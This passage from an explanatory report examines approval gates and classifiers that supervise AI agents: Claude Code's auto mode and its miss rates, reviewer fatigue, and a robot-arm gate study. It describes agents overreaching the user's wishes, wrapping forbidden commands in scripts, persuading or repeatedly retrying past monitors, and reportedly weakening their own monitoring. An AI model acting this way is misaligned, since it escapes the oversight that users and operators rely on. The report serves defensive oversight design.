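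The classifier also makes mistakes, and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

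The classifier's first stage quickly flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders those flags. The second stage reduced false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but it also raised the share of missed overreaching actions from 6.6 to 17 per cent. A company could have a person review the actions on which the two stages disagree, but here that would have included about 8 per cent of ordinary actions, which might bring the fatigue back.

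### Asking less often

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says a reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it says agents carry out longer sequences of actions with less oversight but remain unreliable at complex tasks. Longer sequences leave a reviewer with less time for each action, and automation bias makes it easier to accept whatever the agent proposes.

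*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action in long sequences. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, based on how risky and reversible an action is, and relaxing the requirement as an agent proves reliable. An agent might edit files freely in a project that keeps old versions, but stop for a person's approval before deleting a customer database.

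People seem to engage more with larger decisions. In Claude Code's records, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections were surely about design or taste rather than safety. Even when a plan is good, the agent may not follow it, though Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that it would.

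Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping related actions into one review, rotating reviewers, and having someone other than the agent's user approve actions, since the user wants the task finished. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers still notice them. If a reviewer misses one, the organisation can schedule a break or more training. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of whether reviewers notice planted errors.

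### A working gate does not show good judgement

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested an approval gate on a simulated mobile robot arm. In spaces that the robot shared with people, medium- and high-risk actions needed human approval. The gate blocked every unapproved request, and all of them went through when the researchers removed it.

The simulation drew approvals at random instead of asking people. The test therefore shows that the gate enforces refusals, but not whether people would refuse the right requests. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave human judgement to a future user study.

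The difference matters for the overall level of protection. If a reviewer refuses a share *c* of dangerous requests and the gate enforces a share *g* of those refusals, together they stop

*c* × *g*

of the dangerous requests. With a perfect gate and reviewers like the testers in Anthropic's study, that is 0.136 × 1, or 13.6 per cent. Random approval with even odds would stop 50 per cent of dangerous requests, but also 50 per cent of safe ones. An evaluation of an approval system therefore needs requests whose danger the evaluators know in advance, and it has to count wrongly refused requests as well as missed dangers.

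### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands may also be able to change the program that supervises it. Qin and colleagues put their gate in a separate layer, and the robot can act only through that layer. They found no action in the logs that had reached the robot without passing the required checks. If the gate fails, the design halts everything, which is usually a tolerable default for a software agent.

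Users often create ways around the gate. Anthropic found that 5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had permanently allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. An agent with such permission can put a forbidden command in a script and run the script. Auto mode suspends these broad permissions so that the commands go through the classifier. It also blocks attempts to disable logging or change the agent's own permissions.

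An agent might also persuade its supervisor to allow a harmful action. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations from the classifier's input so that Claude cannot convince it that a deletion is harmless or that the user has already agreed. Anthropic also removes the web pages and files that Claude has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Restoring both the explanations and this material made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions. SafePred's world model, by contrast, takes the agent's reasoning as input, so a mistaken or manipulated agent could influence its own supervisor.

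The classifier is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If each attempt at a dangerous goal had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting past it, the chance of at least one success would be 43 per cent over three attempts and 84 per cent over ten. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, or ends the run if no user is available.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. An agent told to leave its monitor alone may still interfere with it, because it may misread the instruction or find an apparent exception. Zhou and colleagues describe systems that enforce permissions outside the model, with organisation-wide limits that individual projects cannot override. The account the agent runs under should not have permission to edit those limits, stop the monitor or delete its logs.
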